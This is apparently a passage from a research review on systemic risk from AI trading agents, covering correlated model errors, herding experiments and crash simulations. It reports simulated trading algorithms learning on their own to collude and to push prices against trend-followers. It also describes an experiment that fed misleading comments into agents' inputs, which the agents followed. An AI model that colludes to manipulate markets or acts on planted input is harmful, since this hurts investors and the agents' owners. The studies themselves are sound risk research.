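Two clients whose agents run on the same model should be more alike than two whose agents run on different models. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much. Their agents bet on the answers to quiz questions, each with one right and one wrong option. To express the similarity, they calculate how many independent forecasters a group is worth:

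N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

A group's effective number of independent forecasters equals σ², the variance of a single forecaster's error, divided by the variance of the group's average error. With ten copies of one small Llama model, the correlation between errors was 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were equivalent to hardly more. The ten-agent market got 67.6 percent of the questions right, compared with 70.2 percent for one agent alone, a difference within the margin of error.

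Across four families of small open models, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Mixing models therefore helps, but the benefit soon levels off. At a correlation of 0.40, even a thousand agents are equivalent to only about 2.5 independent ones. The figures from Ross and colleagues imply a limit of about 2.1, which is surprisingly close given how different the task was.

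Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers train a model to give answers that people prefer. In the clearest comparison, the correlation between copies of one model rose from 0.56 before this training to 0.80 after it. For a larger version of the model, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75. The training seems to concentrate a model's responses on one answer, so running the model again usually produces the same one.

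Owners can make their agents somewhat less alike. Increasing the randomness of the model's output within the usual range lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, with little loss of accuracy. Giving ten agents different roles, such as a sceptic or a statistician, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. Clients who write their own instructions may already be varying their agents in a similar way without meaning to.

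The quiz probably exaggerates the problem, because its questions target common misconceptions, which models are likely to have learned from the same texts. But studies using other questions also find shared errors. Ross and colleagues cite two such studies. Kim and co-authors found roughly 60 percent agreement on wrong answers among more than 350 language models, and Goel and co-authors found that such agreement increases with capability.

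Evidence from trading itself is thinner. *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading*, a Risk.net article, reports that finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira found strategies generated by language models surprisingly effective but saw "very strange, correlated trading behaviour". *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) supports part of this. It placed language models in a laboratory market where human traders tend to create bubbles. According to a survey, *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), each single-model market had 20 identical copies of one of six models. The agents' final portfolios were closer in value to one another than people's usually are. Prices also stayed near the asset's true value, so similarity coincided with a calmer market in that experiment.

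### When agreement helps the market

Agents that agree can correct prices faster. In a simulated market for one share, Ross and colleagues gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents running on one of three models. The share's true value rose from $100 to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 at two thirds. The price followed the true value more closely as the number of AI agents increased. With only AI agents, the remaining gap between the two was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously.

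Each agent saw an estimate of the share's true value. To test what happens when agents share bad information, the researchers added eight comments to every agent's input in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower one. If the share was worth $120 and traded at $100, an agent that believed the comments would value it at about $92 to $96 and sell. With only AI agents in the market, the average gap between price and value grew to between five and seven times the gap with only random traders. Under neutral comments, every order had pushed the price toward the true value. Under the misleading comments, 68 percent of the Gemini model's orders did so, as did 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's.

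Each setting had only three to five runs. A more important weakness is that the market included random traders but no bargain hunters. In a real market, a share worth $120 that sells for $90 attracts investors who have not read the comments or don't believe them, and their buying limits the error. The experiment shows that language models can all be misled by the same false story, and that adding more of them then makes the price less accurate. The effect could be much smaller in a mixed market.

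### Agents that ignore the crowd

In those experiments, the agents traded alike because they had similar models or the same information. People also trade alike because they copy each other, which language models seem less likely to do.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, repeated a classic experiment originally run with 32 finance professionals. Participants take turns trading an asset that is worth either 100 or 0. Each sees the current price, everyone's earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. *Herding* means following the earlier trades regardless of one's own signal.

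Across versions of the experiment, four language models followed their own signal in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. The models traded regardless of their own signal in 0 to 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for people. When the models did this, they usually traded against the crowd.

This was partly a mistake. In one case most earlier traders had sold, and the price had dropped to 15.52. An agent with a bad signal reasoned that the asset still had a 30 percent chance of being worth 100, so it was worth 30 and cheap. But the price already reflected other people's bad signals. Combining it with the agent's own signal gives

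0.1552 × 0.3 ÷ (0.1552 × 0.3 + 0.8448 × 0.7) = 0.073,

so the asset was worth about 7.30, and the agent was paying twice that. Buying of this kind cushions a fall in the market, at the agent's owner's expense. An options agent that reasoned the same way might sell more puts on a share simply because it had dropped, even if the drop was a response to bad news.

Owners want profits, so they may train away the models' tendency not to follow the crowd. When Hansen and Lee told the models under what conditions herding would be profitable, the models herded. In the version where herding was the best choice in 82 percent of decisions, they herded in 47 percent, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* points out that rational herding adds to tail risk just as irrational herding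 does, because the market must absorb the same orders either way.

In another, more worrying variation, the researchers used red for the good signal and green for the bad one, reversing the usual convention, and explained this to the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Every account running on the older model would have traded in the wrong direction at once, without copying one another. So a low rate of herding doesn't show that agents will act independently. The experiment also gave each participant a separate signal, whereas real agents often read the same news.

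Language models also share other human habits. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that AI traders expect recent price trends to continue and show the *disposition effect*, a tendency to sell winning investments too early and hold losing ones too long. They also act on their expectations more consistently than small investors do. If many agents expect a fall to continue, that consistency would make their selling more uniform. The paper also finds that different prompts can change these habits, so results from one prompt may not carry over to another.

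### The choice to run or stay

In a crisis, traders may also sell together because each expects the others to sell. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models this as a choice between selling at once ("running") and staying. Let θ be the largest fraction of traders who can run without causing a crisis. A trader who runs has a payoff of zero. One who stays pays a cost c, and receives b if there is no crisis.

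Traders don't know what the others will do. In the model, a trader on the borderline between running and staying considers every fraction of runners, from none to all, equally likely. The probability of no crisis is then θ, and staying earns θb − c on average. This is zero at

θ* = c ÷ b,

and if the market is weaker than θ*, traders run. With b at $5 and c at $2, θ* is 0.4. A market that could survive 30 percent of its traders selling therefore collapses, although everyone would have been better off if they had all stayed.

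AI can give traders more precise private information, which leaves the threshold θ* unchanged but makes the outcome more extreme, because almost all traders end up on the same side of it. If traders rely mainly on shared information instead, a general run and general calm can both become possible in the same market, and the shared news may determine which one happens. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI agents to depend more on shared information because the agents use similar data and designs.

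Speed moves the line itself. Suppose a fraction μ of traders are AI agents that always get out in time, while people manage it with probability p. Then

θ* = (c ÷ b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

If p is 0.5 in the example, θ* is 0.2 with no AI agents, 0.3 when they are half the market and 0.4 when they are the whole market. A market that can withstand 25 percent of its traders selling would survive in the first case and collapse in the other two.

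None of that depends on intelligence, though. A conventional algorithm that sold quickly would have the same effect, and a slow retail agent would not, unless it had left a stop-loss order with the broker. The model also describes only what could happen and contains no data on how AI agents behave. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably reduce everyday volatility but increase tail risk. This fits the record of high-frequency traders in single-stock moves and in wider falls.

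Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated a similar choice. Investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund, which can fail if too many do. The researchers used two kinds of AI investor. One used *Q-learning*, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and updates it after each result. The other used language models.

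The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund was healthy. During training, staying invested occasionally led to a total loss, which lowered the value the algorithm assigned to staying. The algorithm then chose to stay less often and had fewer chances to learn that staying was usually profitable. An option-selling agent trained this way could stop selling puts after one bad month, and agents trained on the same price history could all stop at the same time.

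The language models never withdrew from a healthy fund. When its condition was middling, some withdrew and some stayed, although they were identical and had identical instructions, because some predicted that the others would leave and some didn't. Giving each model slightly different private information about the fund made their decisions agree. Anand and colleagues see this as a remedy for unpredictability, but in a market it could help or harm, since agents that make the same decision can all sell. It also means that knowing whether agents share a model isn't enough to predict how similarly they will act.

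### Collusion and trend-followers

Agents that learn from profits can also come to act together without any shared error. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators that have some information about an asset's value and trade using Q-learning algorithms. The algorithms learned to trade less and earned more than they would have under competition, since speculators who all trade aggressively compete away much of their profit. They did this without communicating and without anyone intending it.

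*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways trading algorithms come to collude. When there is little random trading, an algorithm that trades too much pushes the price past a threshold, after which the others also trade aggressively and they all earn less. The algorithms learn not to cross that threshold. When there is a lot of random trading, aggressive strategies sometimes lose money by bad luck, and the algorithms abandon them too soon. Goldstein calls this second case "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of random trading, the collusion disappears.

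Both kinds of collusion reduce liquidity, which would raise the loop gain in a crash.

A follow-up, Dou (2026), *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, adds planning, which lets an algorithm consider how today's trade will affect later prices. Its simulated market includes *positive-feedback investors*, who buy after a rise and sell after a fall. The algorithms learned to jointly push the price up or down, let these investors push it further, and then reverse their own trades at a profit. In a falling market, they would sell first and buy back after the positive-feedback investors had sold.

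Such a plan is hard to sustain. Once the price is far from the asset's value, each speculator gains by reversing before the others. If the price never moves far, the speculators can't easily punish one that didn't cooperate. The algorithms still sustained the plan by using rules triggered by prices, and they made the market significantly more fragile when trend-following was strong.

The idea that clever traders can make trend-followers' mistakes worse is much older than AI trading agents. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits it to De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, and derives a version for learning agents. In October 1987 and February 2018, people traded ahead of forced orders they could see coming. The simulations also show that algorithms can find such a strategy and coordinate on it without anyone designing it or agreeing to it.

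Goldstein argues that these results should carry over to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a person in a laboratory, has no information about whether it is in an experiment. That answers one objection, but the simulated market is far simpler than a real one, where rivals change their strategies, new firms arrive, and an algorithm may not get enough repetitions in stable conditions to learn to cooperate. The simulations are strong evidence that the behaviour is possible, but they provide little evidence of how common it would be.

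### Would option-selling agents choose the same puts?

Ross and colleagues used a single share, Begin and colleagues used quiz questions, and Hansen and Lee used an asset worth 0 or 100. No agent in these experiments was asked to choose a strike, an expiry date or an exit. The implications for option sellers are therefore inferred, although some come directly from how options work.

Some agents would trade differently because their clients' accounts hold different shares, start on different days and have different amounts to invest. But agents that sell puts on the same share are more likely to choose the same contract, because exchanges offer only certain strikes and expiry dates. If strikes are $5 apart, and one agent wants a strike of $93.40 and another wants $96.80, both will probably sell the $95 put. Guides to the wheel also repeat a few conventions, such as selling options with 30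 to 45 days to expiry, and a model trained on those guides is likely to suggest them to anyone who asks for steady income.

If many agents sell the same put, they first reduce their own profits. In the earlier example, about 29 cents of the $1.20 premium was expected profit. If the agents' selling lowers implied volatility by 3.3 percentage points, that expected profit disappears, but each client still bears the full loss in a crash.

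While the agents hold their positions, the dealers who bought their puts can steady the share price by hedging. If the agents have full cash backing and no exit rule, nothing forces the dealers to reverse their purchases before expiry. Ten thousand agents running the same wheel strategy under these conditions would probably be good for the market, though the strategy would be risky for their owners.

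The risk to the market comes from many agents exiting together. Suppose 10,000 agents have each sold one of these puts to dealers and follow the common rule of buying it back if its price doubles. A fall in the share to about $96.50 would trigger that rule. The dealers would then no longer need the roughly 41 shares per contract they held as a hedge, and would sell 410,000 shares, worth about $40 million, at nearly the same moment. If some agents exit when the put reaches $1.80 and others wait for $3.60, the selling spreads over share prices from about $98 to $94. That gives buyers more time, but a fall of 6 percent would still trigger every exit.

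Agents that have sold puts on a hundred different companies could still all exit on the same afternoon. A jump in implied volatility can trigger the same exit rule even if the share price hasn't fallen, and a market-wide scare raises implied volatility for most companies at once. In August 2007, funds with similar positions caused each other losses even though they had no common exit rule. Option sellers could have both similar positions and a common exit rule.

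The habits found in experiments could also keep agents from all exiting at once. An agent with the disposition effect would take small profits early and hold on to a losing short put. An agent that bought against the crowd, as Hansen and Lee's agents did, might sell another put. Either habit would delay the forced selling and its effect on the market, but the client's loss could grow until a margin call forced the trade anyway.

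Researchers could test much of this cheaply. They could give many agents the same request for income, the same account and the same list of options, then record which contract each one sells and when it would buy it back. Repeating the test with different models and differently worded requests would show what makes the choices diverge, and repeating it with prices from a falling market would show whether the agents exit at the same time. Kohli has simulated what happens to prices when many agents depend on few providers, but the result for option sellers would also depend on which contracts the agents sell and when they buy them back. Brokers could count how many of their agents hold the same put and check the prices at which their stop-loss orders would trigger. They would not see an exit rule that exists only in a model's instructions until the agent used it.

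## What happens when many AI agents trade in a simulated market

If many agents sell at the same time, the damage depends on how quickly other traders buy. Experiments on agents' choices can't measure that, so two studies from 2026 put the agents into simulated markets. Wang and Saxena follow one stock second by second for an hour, and Kohli follows 20 stocks day by day for years. Both can repeat the same shock with and without the agents and compare the prices, which nobody can do in a real crash.

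### What three models do when a share falls

Wang and Saxena first measured how language models react to falling prices. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same 108 descriptions of a market, three times each. Each description listed a share's recent prices and the agent's position of 300 shares, either just bought or held at a 3 percent loss. The price change over the previous five minutes ranged from −6 to +6 percent. Half the descriptions also contained an unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation.

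Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had dropped 6 percent and the position was losing money. Gemini sold losing positions in at most a third of cases and often bought more after a fall if it had just bought the shares.

The agents in the simulation buy and sell with these measured probabilities. Each manages 300 shares worth $100 apiece and decides once every four minutes, roughly the time TradingAgents took. The agents decide at different moments within that interval. An agent that sells sends its whole position as one order.

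The other main participants are value traders, who know the share is worth $100 and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that. Each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004, or by up to five times as much after a volatile minute.

In the main test, an outside seller sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. Without agents, the price drops 9.2 percent and recovers within minutes. This drop is roughly equal to the market's total drop on 6 May 2010, including the hours of decline before the steepest part. The drop is still 9.2 percent with 400 Luna agents, but it grows to 10.8 percent with 400 Gemini agents and 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents.

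So the amplification comes from agents that sell because the price has fallen. Their owners lose money too. The DeepSeek agents sold two-thirds of their shares at least 5 percent below value, and when the crash reversed, their owners ended up 6.9 percent behind someone who had held the shares. On a $30,000 position, that is about $2,070.

### Why faster agents make the fall deeper

A simple calculation explains most of these results. The outside seller sells 733 shares a second. The value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price has fallen, so their buying matches his selling once the price is down $9.17 (733 ÷ 80). If 400 agents each sell 300 shares within one four-minute cycle, they add 500 shares a second to the selling, and the price has to fall about $15.40 before buying matches it. The table compares these calculated falls with the simulated falls for DeepSeek agents.

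| Agents | Time between decisions | Total sales per second | Fall by this arithmetic | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 200 | 4 minutes | 983 | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| 400 | 4 minutes | 1,233 | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| 800 | 4 minutes | 1,733 | 21.7% | 23.7% |
| 400 | 2 minutes | 1,733 | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| 400 | 1 minute | 2,733 | 34.2% | 35.9% |

The arithmetic doesn't account for agents that don't sell, which make the simulated fall smaller, or for the rise in price impact during turbulence, which makes it larger. Without that rise, the simulated fall is 13.4 percent instead of 17.3 percent.

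Deciding faster therefore doesn't protect owners when every agent does it. A single fast agent might sell before the others, but when all 400 decide every minute, they compete for the same buyers in a quarter of the time.

Spreading out the decisions helps for the same reason. When each agent has its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the fall is 13.3 percent. Splitting each sale into four orders over one cycle reduces it to 11.2 percent.

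A deeper market makes the crash smaller, but the agents still worsen it by a similar proportion. With twice as many value traders, the price falls 4.6 percent without agents and 8.6 percent with them. With half as many, the falls are 18.4 and 31.6 percent. Depth matters more for small shocks. Sales of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lower the price by 2.6 percent without agents and 6.7 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents. In a market twice as deep, the fall with agents is 2.2 percent.

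Mixing the three models in equal numbers gives a fall of 12.8 percent, compared with an average of 12.4 percent when each model is tested separately, so variety itself brings no extra benefit. The mixture does better than DeepSeek alone because two-thirds of its agents run models that sell less readily.

The instructions given to agents can affect the size of a crash, as can the choice of model. Wang and Saxena gave Luna five different investor descriptions, including a momentum trader who follows price trends, and divided the 400 agents among them. The fall deepened from 9.2 to 12.7 percent. A model that is harmless with one prompt can therefore amplify a crash with another, so a broker that knows only which model its customers use can't tell whether their agents would amplify a crash.

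News can also trigger selling. After the unconfirmed report, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold, and Luna sold in 77 percent of cases. With 400 agents of any of the three models, the report alone lowered the price by more than 9 percent, compared with 0.1 percent in a market without agents. Luna's insensitivity to prices did not prevent the drop, because the report reached all the agents directly.

### Stopping the agents, or selling for them

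Wang and Saxena then tested several controls on the same shocks. One freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. Another stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent on a full position. A third lets agents act on news only if a second source confirms it. They also added the pause that US exchanges apply to individual large stocks. The figures are for 400 DeepSeek agents.

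| Control | Large outside sale | Small outside sale | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| Freeze orders after a sharp fall | 9.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Halt an agent after a 3 percent loss | 9.2% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Require a second news source | 17.3% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Exchange pause | 12.9% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| *No agents in the market* | 9.2% | 2.6% | 0.1% |

Freezing orders or halting the agents completely removes the amplification of the large sale, while the exchange pause removes only about half. The pause depends on the gap between the price and its average over the previous five minutes. When the agents sell over four minutes, that average falls along with the price, which keeps the gap smaller. After the false report, the pause never started in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

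With an ordinary stop-loss, which also acts at a 3 percent loss but sells the agent's shares instead of halting the agent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their limits, so the loop gain was above one. At the price impact the simulation uses in calm markets, selling all 120,000 of the agents' shares at once would lower the price by $48, and the impact rises during a crash. The other 50 runs were probably those that combined Luna with the small sale, because that sale lowers the price by only 2.6 percent and Luna adds nothing to that drop.

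Freezing the agents' other orders doesn't help if the stop-losses can still execute. In all 150 of those runs, the large outside sale ended in collapse. Two owners could both tell their agents to "limit my loss to 3 percent" and cause very different amounts of damage, depending on whether the software stops trading or sells when it reaches that limit.

Halting can also interrupt trading when there is no shock. In an hour without one, the freeze interrupted trading among 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and among 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the agents' own trades moved the price enough to trigger it. A less sensitive trigger reduced these false alarms while still preventing almost all of the amplification.

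To test whether a halt would trap owners when bad news is true, Wang and Saxena lowered the share's real value by 8 percent, to $92. Without controls, the agents pushed the price down to about $82 or $83, and their owners finished 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price settled close to $92.

But waiting is almost certain to work in this market, because the value traders always return the price to its true value within the hour. A share that fell for six months would be a much harder test. The agents also own their shares outright, so a halted agent loses nothing more if the price recovers. An agent that has sold puts on margin can't simply be left halted, because its broker may close the position in the meantime.

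### AI advisers that share risk rules

A one-hour simulation also can't show how selling builds up over days, or what happens when agents move money between companies. Kohli models AI advisers that each manage a client's portfolio of 20 shares and cash. Each adviser checks its client's risk daily and trades if necessary. Clients consult their advisers more often after large market moves, and each consultation can change the portfolio.

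Half the clients have a volatility target. Thirty percent have a rule that halves their investments once the portfolio falls 15 percent from its peak. These rules are fixed in advance, and none of the advisers is an actual language model.

The share returns come from 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. Kohli rearranges them in blocks averaging 20 days, which keeps calm and turbulent periods together. The advisers' trades then move prices away from this path. For each share, let F be the backlog of orders that the market has not yet absorbed, measured in days of normal trading volume. About 5 percent of it disappears each day. If σ is the share's daily volatility, the backlog changes the price by

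σ × √F,

upwards if the backlog consists of purchases and downwards if it consists of sales. With daily volatility of 2 percent, a backlog of a quarter of a day's volume moves the price 1 percent, and a full day's volume moves it 2 percent.

To measure the danger to the market, Kohli isolates the part of each five-day index move that the advisers caused, then looks at the 1 percent of periods in which they lowered the index most. When the advisers manage 5 percent of the market, their trades lower the index by at least 1.41 percent in those periods. The minimum fall is 0.62 percent when they manage 1 percent of the market and 2.16 percent when they manage 15 percent.

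Kohli also compares the AI advisers with an older kind of automated adviser that holds the same views but reviews each client monthly, on staggered dates. The tail measure is about one and a half to two times as high with the AI advisers. This comparison is more useful for judging what AI changes, because many clients without an AI adviser would use another automated one.

### Why shared models matter less than shared rules

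About 80 percent of the simulated clients have advisers whose views come from one AI provider, in line with that provider's share of chatbot use in September 2026. Different providers' views are also partly alike, based on the correlation from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. Kohli calculates that the advisers together are as varied as about two independent investors. Yet dividing the clients equally among ten providers does not change the tail measure.

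This is because the advisers mostly favour some shares over others. If every adviser prefers company A to company B, they all buy A and sell B. That can move both prices sharply, but it barely changes the index. A risk rule sells A and B together, and it does so for many clients on the same day because it responds to the same rise in volatility.

Independent views even produce slightly more market-wide selling in some runs because the price formula uses a square root. Suppose the risk rules sell 4 units of every share. A share with no backlog falls by 2, from 0 to −2. A popular share with 25 units of earlier purchases falls by only 0.4, from 5 to 4.6, and an unpopular one with 25 units of earlier sales also falls by 0.4, from −5 to −5.4. Shared views create more of these large backlogs, so the same selling lowers the index less. This effect largely disappeared when Kohli made price impact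 proportional to the backlog, so it may be a product of the formula more than a feature of real markets.

The main result is more robust, but it also depends on what the advisers have views about. When Kohli made every adviser too pessimistic for five days, the index fell 1.22 percent at its worst. It fell 1.05 percent when only the largest provider made this error, and 0.19 percent when one of ten equal providers did. Using several providers protects the market well against one provider's mistake, but not against risk rules that all clients share.

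Changing the rules works much better. Kohli gave clients different volatility targets, different loss thresholds and risk estimates based on longer or shorter histories. These differences alone cut the tail measure by 52 percent. Spreading each trade over five days cut it by 24 percent, and a cap on the advisers' total trading in stressed markets cut it by 35 percent. All three together cut it by 63 percent, with no measurable cost to clients.

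The best remedy depends on the rule everyone follows. Varying the settings cut the tail measure by 65 percent when everyone had a volatility target, but had no clear effect when everyone had a loss limit. Slower selling worked better for loss limits, cutting the measure by 34 percent. Adding random noise to the advisers' views to make them less alike raised turnover and made the tail slightly worse.

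### Replaying 2008 and 2020

Kohli also replayed real market falls with the advisers added. The table shows how much the advisers changed the deepest fall when they managed 10 percent of the market. The ranges are 95 percent intervals from three runs.

| Episode | Fall without the advisers | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | 2.5 deeper (± 0.6) |
| 2008 | 67.8% | 1.5 shallower (± 0.3) |
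| 2011 | 18.8% | 1.8 deeper (± 0.4) |
| 2018 | 23.2% | 0.9 deeper (± 1.5) |
| 2020 | 39.7% | 8.6 deeper (± 1.1) |
| 2022 | 17.8% | 0.2 shallower (± 1.0) |

In 2020 prices fell so fast that the advisers sold during the worst of the crash and deepened it by 858 basis points. In 2008 they sold early in a long decline, at one point pushing prices 6 percent below where they would have been without the advisers. But by the time the market reached its low, much of that effect had faded and the advisers had begun to buy again.

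Covered calls also did worse relative to the market in 2020 than in 2008, though they only missed the rebound and did not deepen the fall. An investor who held covered calls and used such an adviser could be hurt twice by the same kind of crash.

The 858 basis points probably overstate what such advisers would add to a real crash. The returns from 2020 already include selling by the volatility-controlled funds that existed then, so the replay adds more selling of a similar kind. And 10 percent of the US market is several trillion dollars, far more than the $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts.

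### A danger that ordinary volatility does not show

In a ten-year simulation, the index's annual volatility was 19.5 percent without these advisers and 19.7 percent when they managed 15 percent of the market, a difference that a regulator watching volatility would hardly notice. Most of the damage occurred in a few short periods.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* proves a more general version of the point. In its simplest model, today's return is

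rₜ = β × (the sign of yesterday's return) + random news.

Traders follow the last move if β is positive and trade against it if β is negative. Markets with β and −β have exactly the same volatility and frequency of bad days. But when β is as large as the typical news shock, a run of falling days lasts 6.3 days on average in the market where traders follow the last move and 1.2 days in the other. A regulator can tell the two markets apart only by the order of the returns, for example by checking whether falls tend to follow falls.

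Kohli proposes a warning index based on the advisers' combined orders, the market's volatility and the price impact of trades. In 80 simulated markets that he had not used to fit it, the index explained 56 percent of the variation in later tail selling, while provider concentration explained none. This result is promising, but to use the index, a regulator would need data on agents' combined orders that nobody yet collects.

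### Where the two studies disagree

In both markets, the amplification comes from selling in response to falling prices or rising volatility, whether a language model or a fixed rule decides to sell. In Wang and Saxena's market, the model decides whether to sell after a fall, so changing the model changes the risk rule, and replacing Luna with DeepSeek nearly doubles the crash. Kohli keeps the rules separate from the models, so spreading clients over more providers has no effect.

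The danger therefore doesn't require AI, since a fixed rule with DeepSeek's selling habits would produce the same crash. AI agents matter because they could bring those habits to many more accounts, and the habits might go unnoticed until the price falls.

The studies also cover different timescales. Kohli's daily prices would barely show a fall that reverses within an hour, and a one-hour market is too short for a two-week wave of selling. Evidence that varied risk rules help over five days therefore applies only indirectly to a flash crash, although staggered decisions also helped in the one-hour market.

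### Buyers who never leave

The weakest part of both simulations is the supply of buyers. The value traders in Wang and Saxena's market buy 80 shares a second for each dollar of the fall, however far the price falls. Wang and Saxena chose that rate and the size of the outside sale, which together produce the 9.2 percent, and did not fit the market to a real order book. In 2010, many buyers left as the price fell, and leaving this out would make the simulated crashes too mild. But a real fall of 17 percent without news would probably attract investors from outside the market, and leaving them out would make the crashes too severe.

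Kohli uses real returns and realistic trading volumes, so his market is better grounded than his agents. But it also replaces buyers with a formula. The simulation limits the advisers' trading in each share to one day's normal volume and stops them from pushing the index down further once it has fallen 7 percent in a day, so the worst outcomes can't occur. When he made liquidity fall more sharply under stress, one of three simulated markets collapsed. His combination of controls prevented this collapse.

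In other models, buyers can leave the market. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (Rosenzweig, 2026) simulates an order book in which agents trained by reinforcement learning post the bids and offers. If there are fewer than a critical number of agents, at least one side of the book nearly always empties. Even with enough agents, the market works only while buying and selling roughly balance. Persistent selling eventually leaves every agent holding as much as its limit allows, much as the intermediaries reached their limits in 2010. In volatile conditions, the effect of a single large order doesn't fade and can grow.

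Rosenzweig's agents are all alike, so the critical number itself has no practical meaning. But *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its model, the market makers all leave at once when trend-following capital passes a threshold, and they return only after that capital has dropped well below the threshold. If real market makers behave this way, the number of agents could grow for years with little harm until another small increase caused a great deal.

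### How far the numbers carry over

Wang and Saxena find that 1,500 agents can crash a market five times as deep as their basic one after a false report. They point out that 1,500 is about 1 percent of the number of Robinhood's agentic accounts. The comparison is misleading because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one stock, while the average agentic account holds less than $2,000 in total. The 1,500 agents hold $45 million, or about 18 percent of all the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts in late October 2026. Even the 400 agents in the basic market hold as much as roughly 7,000 to 10,000 average accounts.

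That number is still plausible if those accounts were all in one thinly traded company, but not for the whole market. Robinhood's agentic accounts are about 6 percent as large as Waddell & Reed's order. If the simulated agents were equally small relative to the outside seller, the same arithmetic would deepen the fall only from 9.2 to about 9.9 percent.

The agents are simplified as well. Each of DeepSeek's selling probabilities comes from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the 17.3 percent fall mostly stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 percent. Gemini's results were much less stable. With 800 Gemini agents, the share of runs in which the small sale became a crash ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Wang and Saxena also let Luna make live decisions after the false report, and the market crashed as often as it had with the measured probabilities. They did not run that check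 for DeepSeek in the large sale, which produced the 17.3 percent fall.

Fifty runs of one simulation share the same assumptions, so they aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence. Random differences can also be large. The tail measure is 141 basis points in one set of Kohli's runs and 195 in another, though both appear to use the same basic market. His comparisons between rules are more reliable than these levels because each pair of runs has the same clients and news. With the combined controls, the tail measure fell by 59 to 70 percent under all 14 alternative assumptions he tried.

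No other research team seems to have repeated either study, and experiments with different designs give mixed results. Markets were calm in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, but the mixed markets in *Machine Spirits* (2026), which tested 15 language models, could behave very differently from one another without any outside shock. Agents that successfully pursued their own profit could make prices more volatile.

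A November 2026 simulation of Bitcoin crashes adds little, despite its title, because no language model traded in it. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) asked a language model in advance how momentum traders, market makers and others would behave, then used its answers to set the behavior of 100 ordinary rule-based traders. About 18 percent of runs crashed, compared with 15 percent when the settings came from earlier studies.

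Pham and colleagues estimate that reducing leverage would lower the crash rate to about 14 percent, while reducing one-sided order flow would barely change it. But they calculate "leverage" from the speed and acceleration of the price, not from borrowing, so the result mainly shows that prices move sharply just before they crash. It doesn't show that borrowing matters more than agreement among agents. They limit their causal claims to the simulator and report that it produces far too few extreme returns.

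### An experiment with option sellers

None of these markets includes an option seller. Their results can't simply be extended to the wheel, because selling puts can push the share price up or down.

Adding 400 of the earlier margin accounts to Wang and Saxena's market, with each account having sold four $95 puts, gives a rough estimate of how much dealers' hedging could matter. Dealers own the 1,600 puts and hold 40,000 shares as a hedge when the price is $100. If the price falls to $90, they buy about 78,000 more, which would absorb more than a third of the large outside sale and bring their hedge to about 118,000 shares. But if exit rules or margin calls then closed all the puts, the dealers would sell all 118,000 shares, almost exactly as many as the 400 agents own in the original simulation.

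The danger would be greater if customers had bought options from the dealers instead. *Beta-Dependent Gamma Feedback and Endogenous Volatility Amplification in Option Markets* (2025) gives the loop gain from the dealers' hedging as λG, where λ is the price impact of one share and G is the number of shares the dealers must trade for each $1 move. At the simulation's calm price impact of $0.0004, λG reaches one when G is 2,500 shares. Dealers would reach that after selling about 500 one-month options with strikes near the share price. The number is this low because the simulated market is thin, and the calculation leaves out the value traders.

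To replace these guesses with data, researchers could first repeat Wang and Saxena's questions with a sold put in the account and measure how often each model holds the put, buys it back, rolls it or sells another. The simulated market would then need option prices that rise with demand, dealers who hedge, brokers who check margin, and market makers who can leave.

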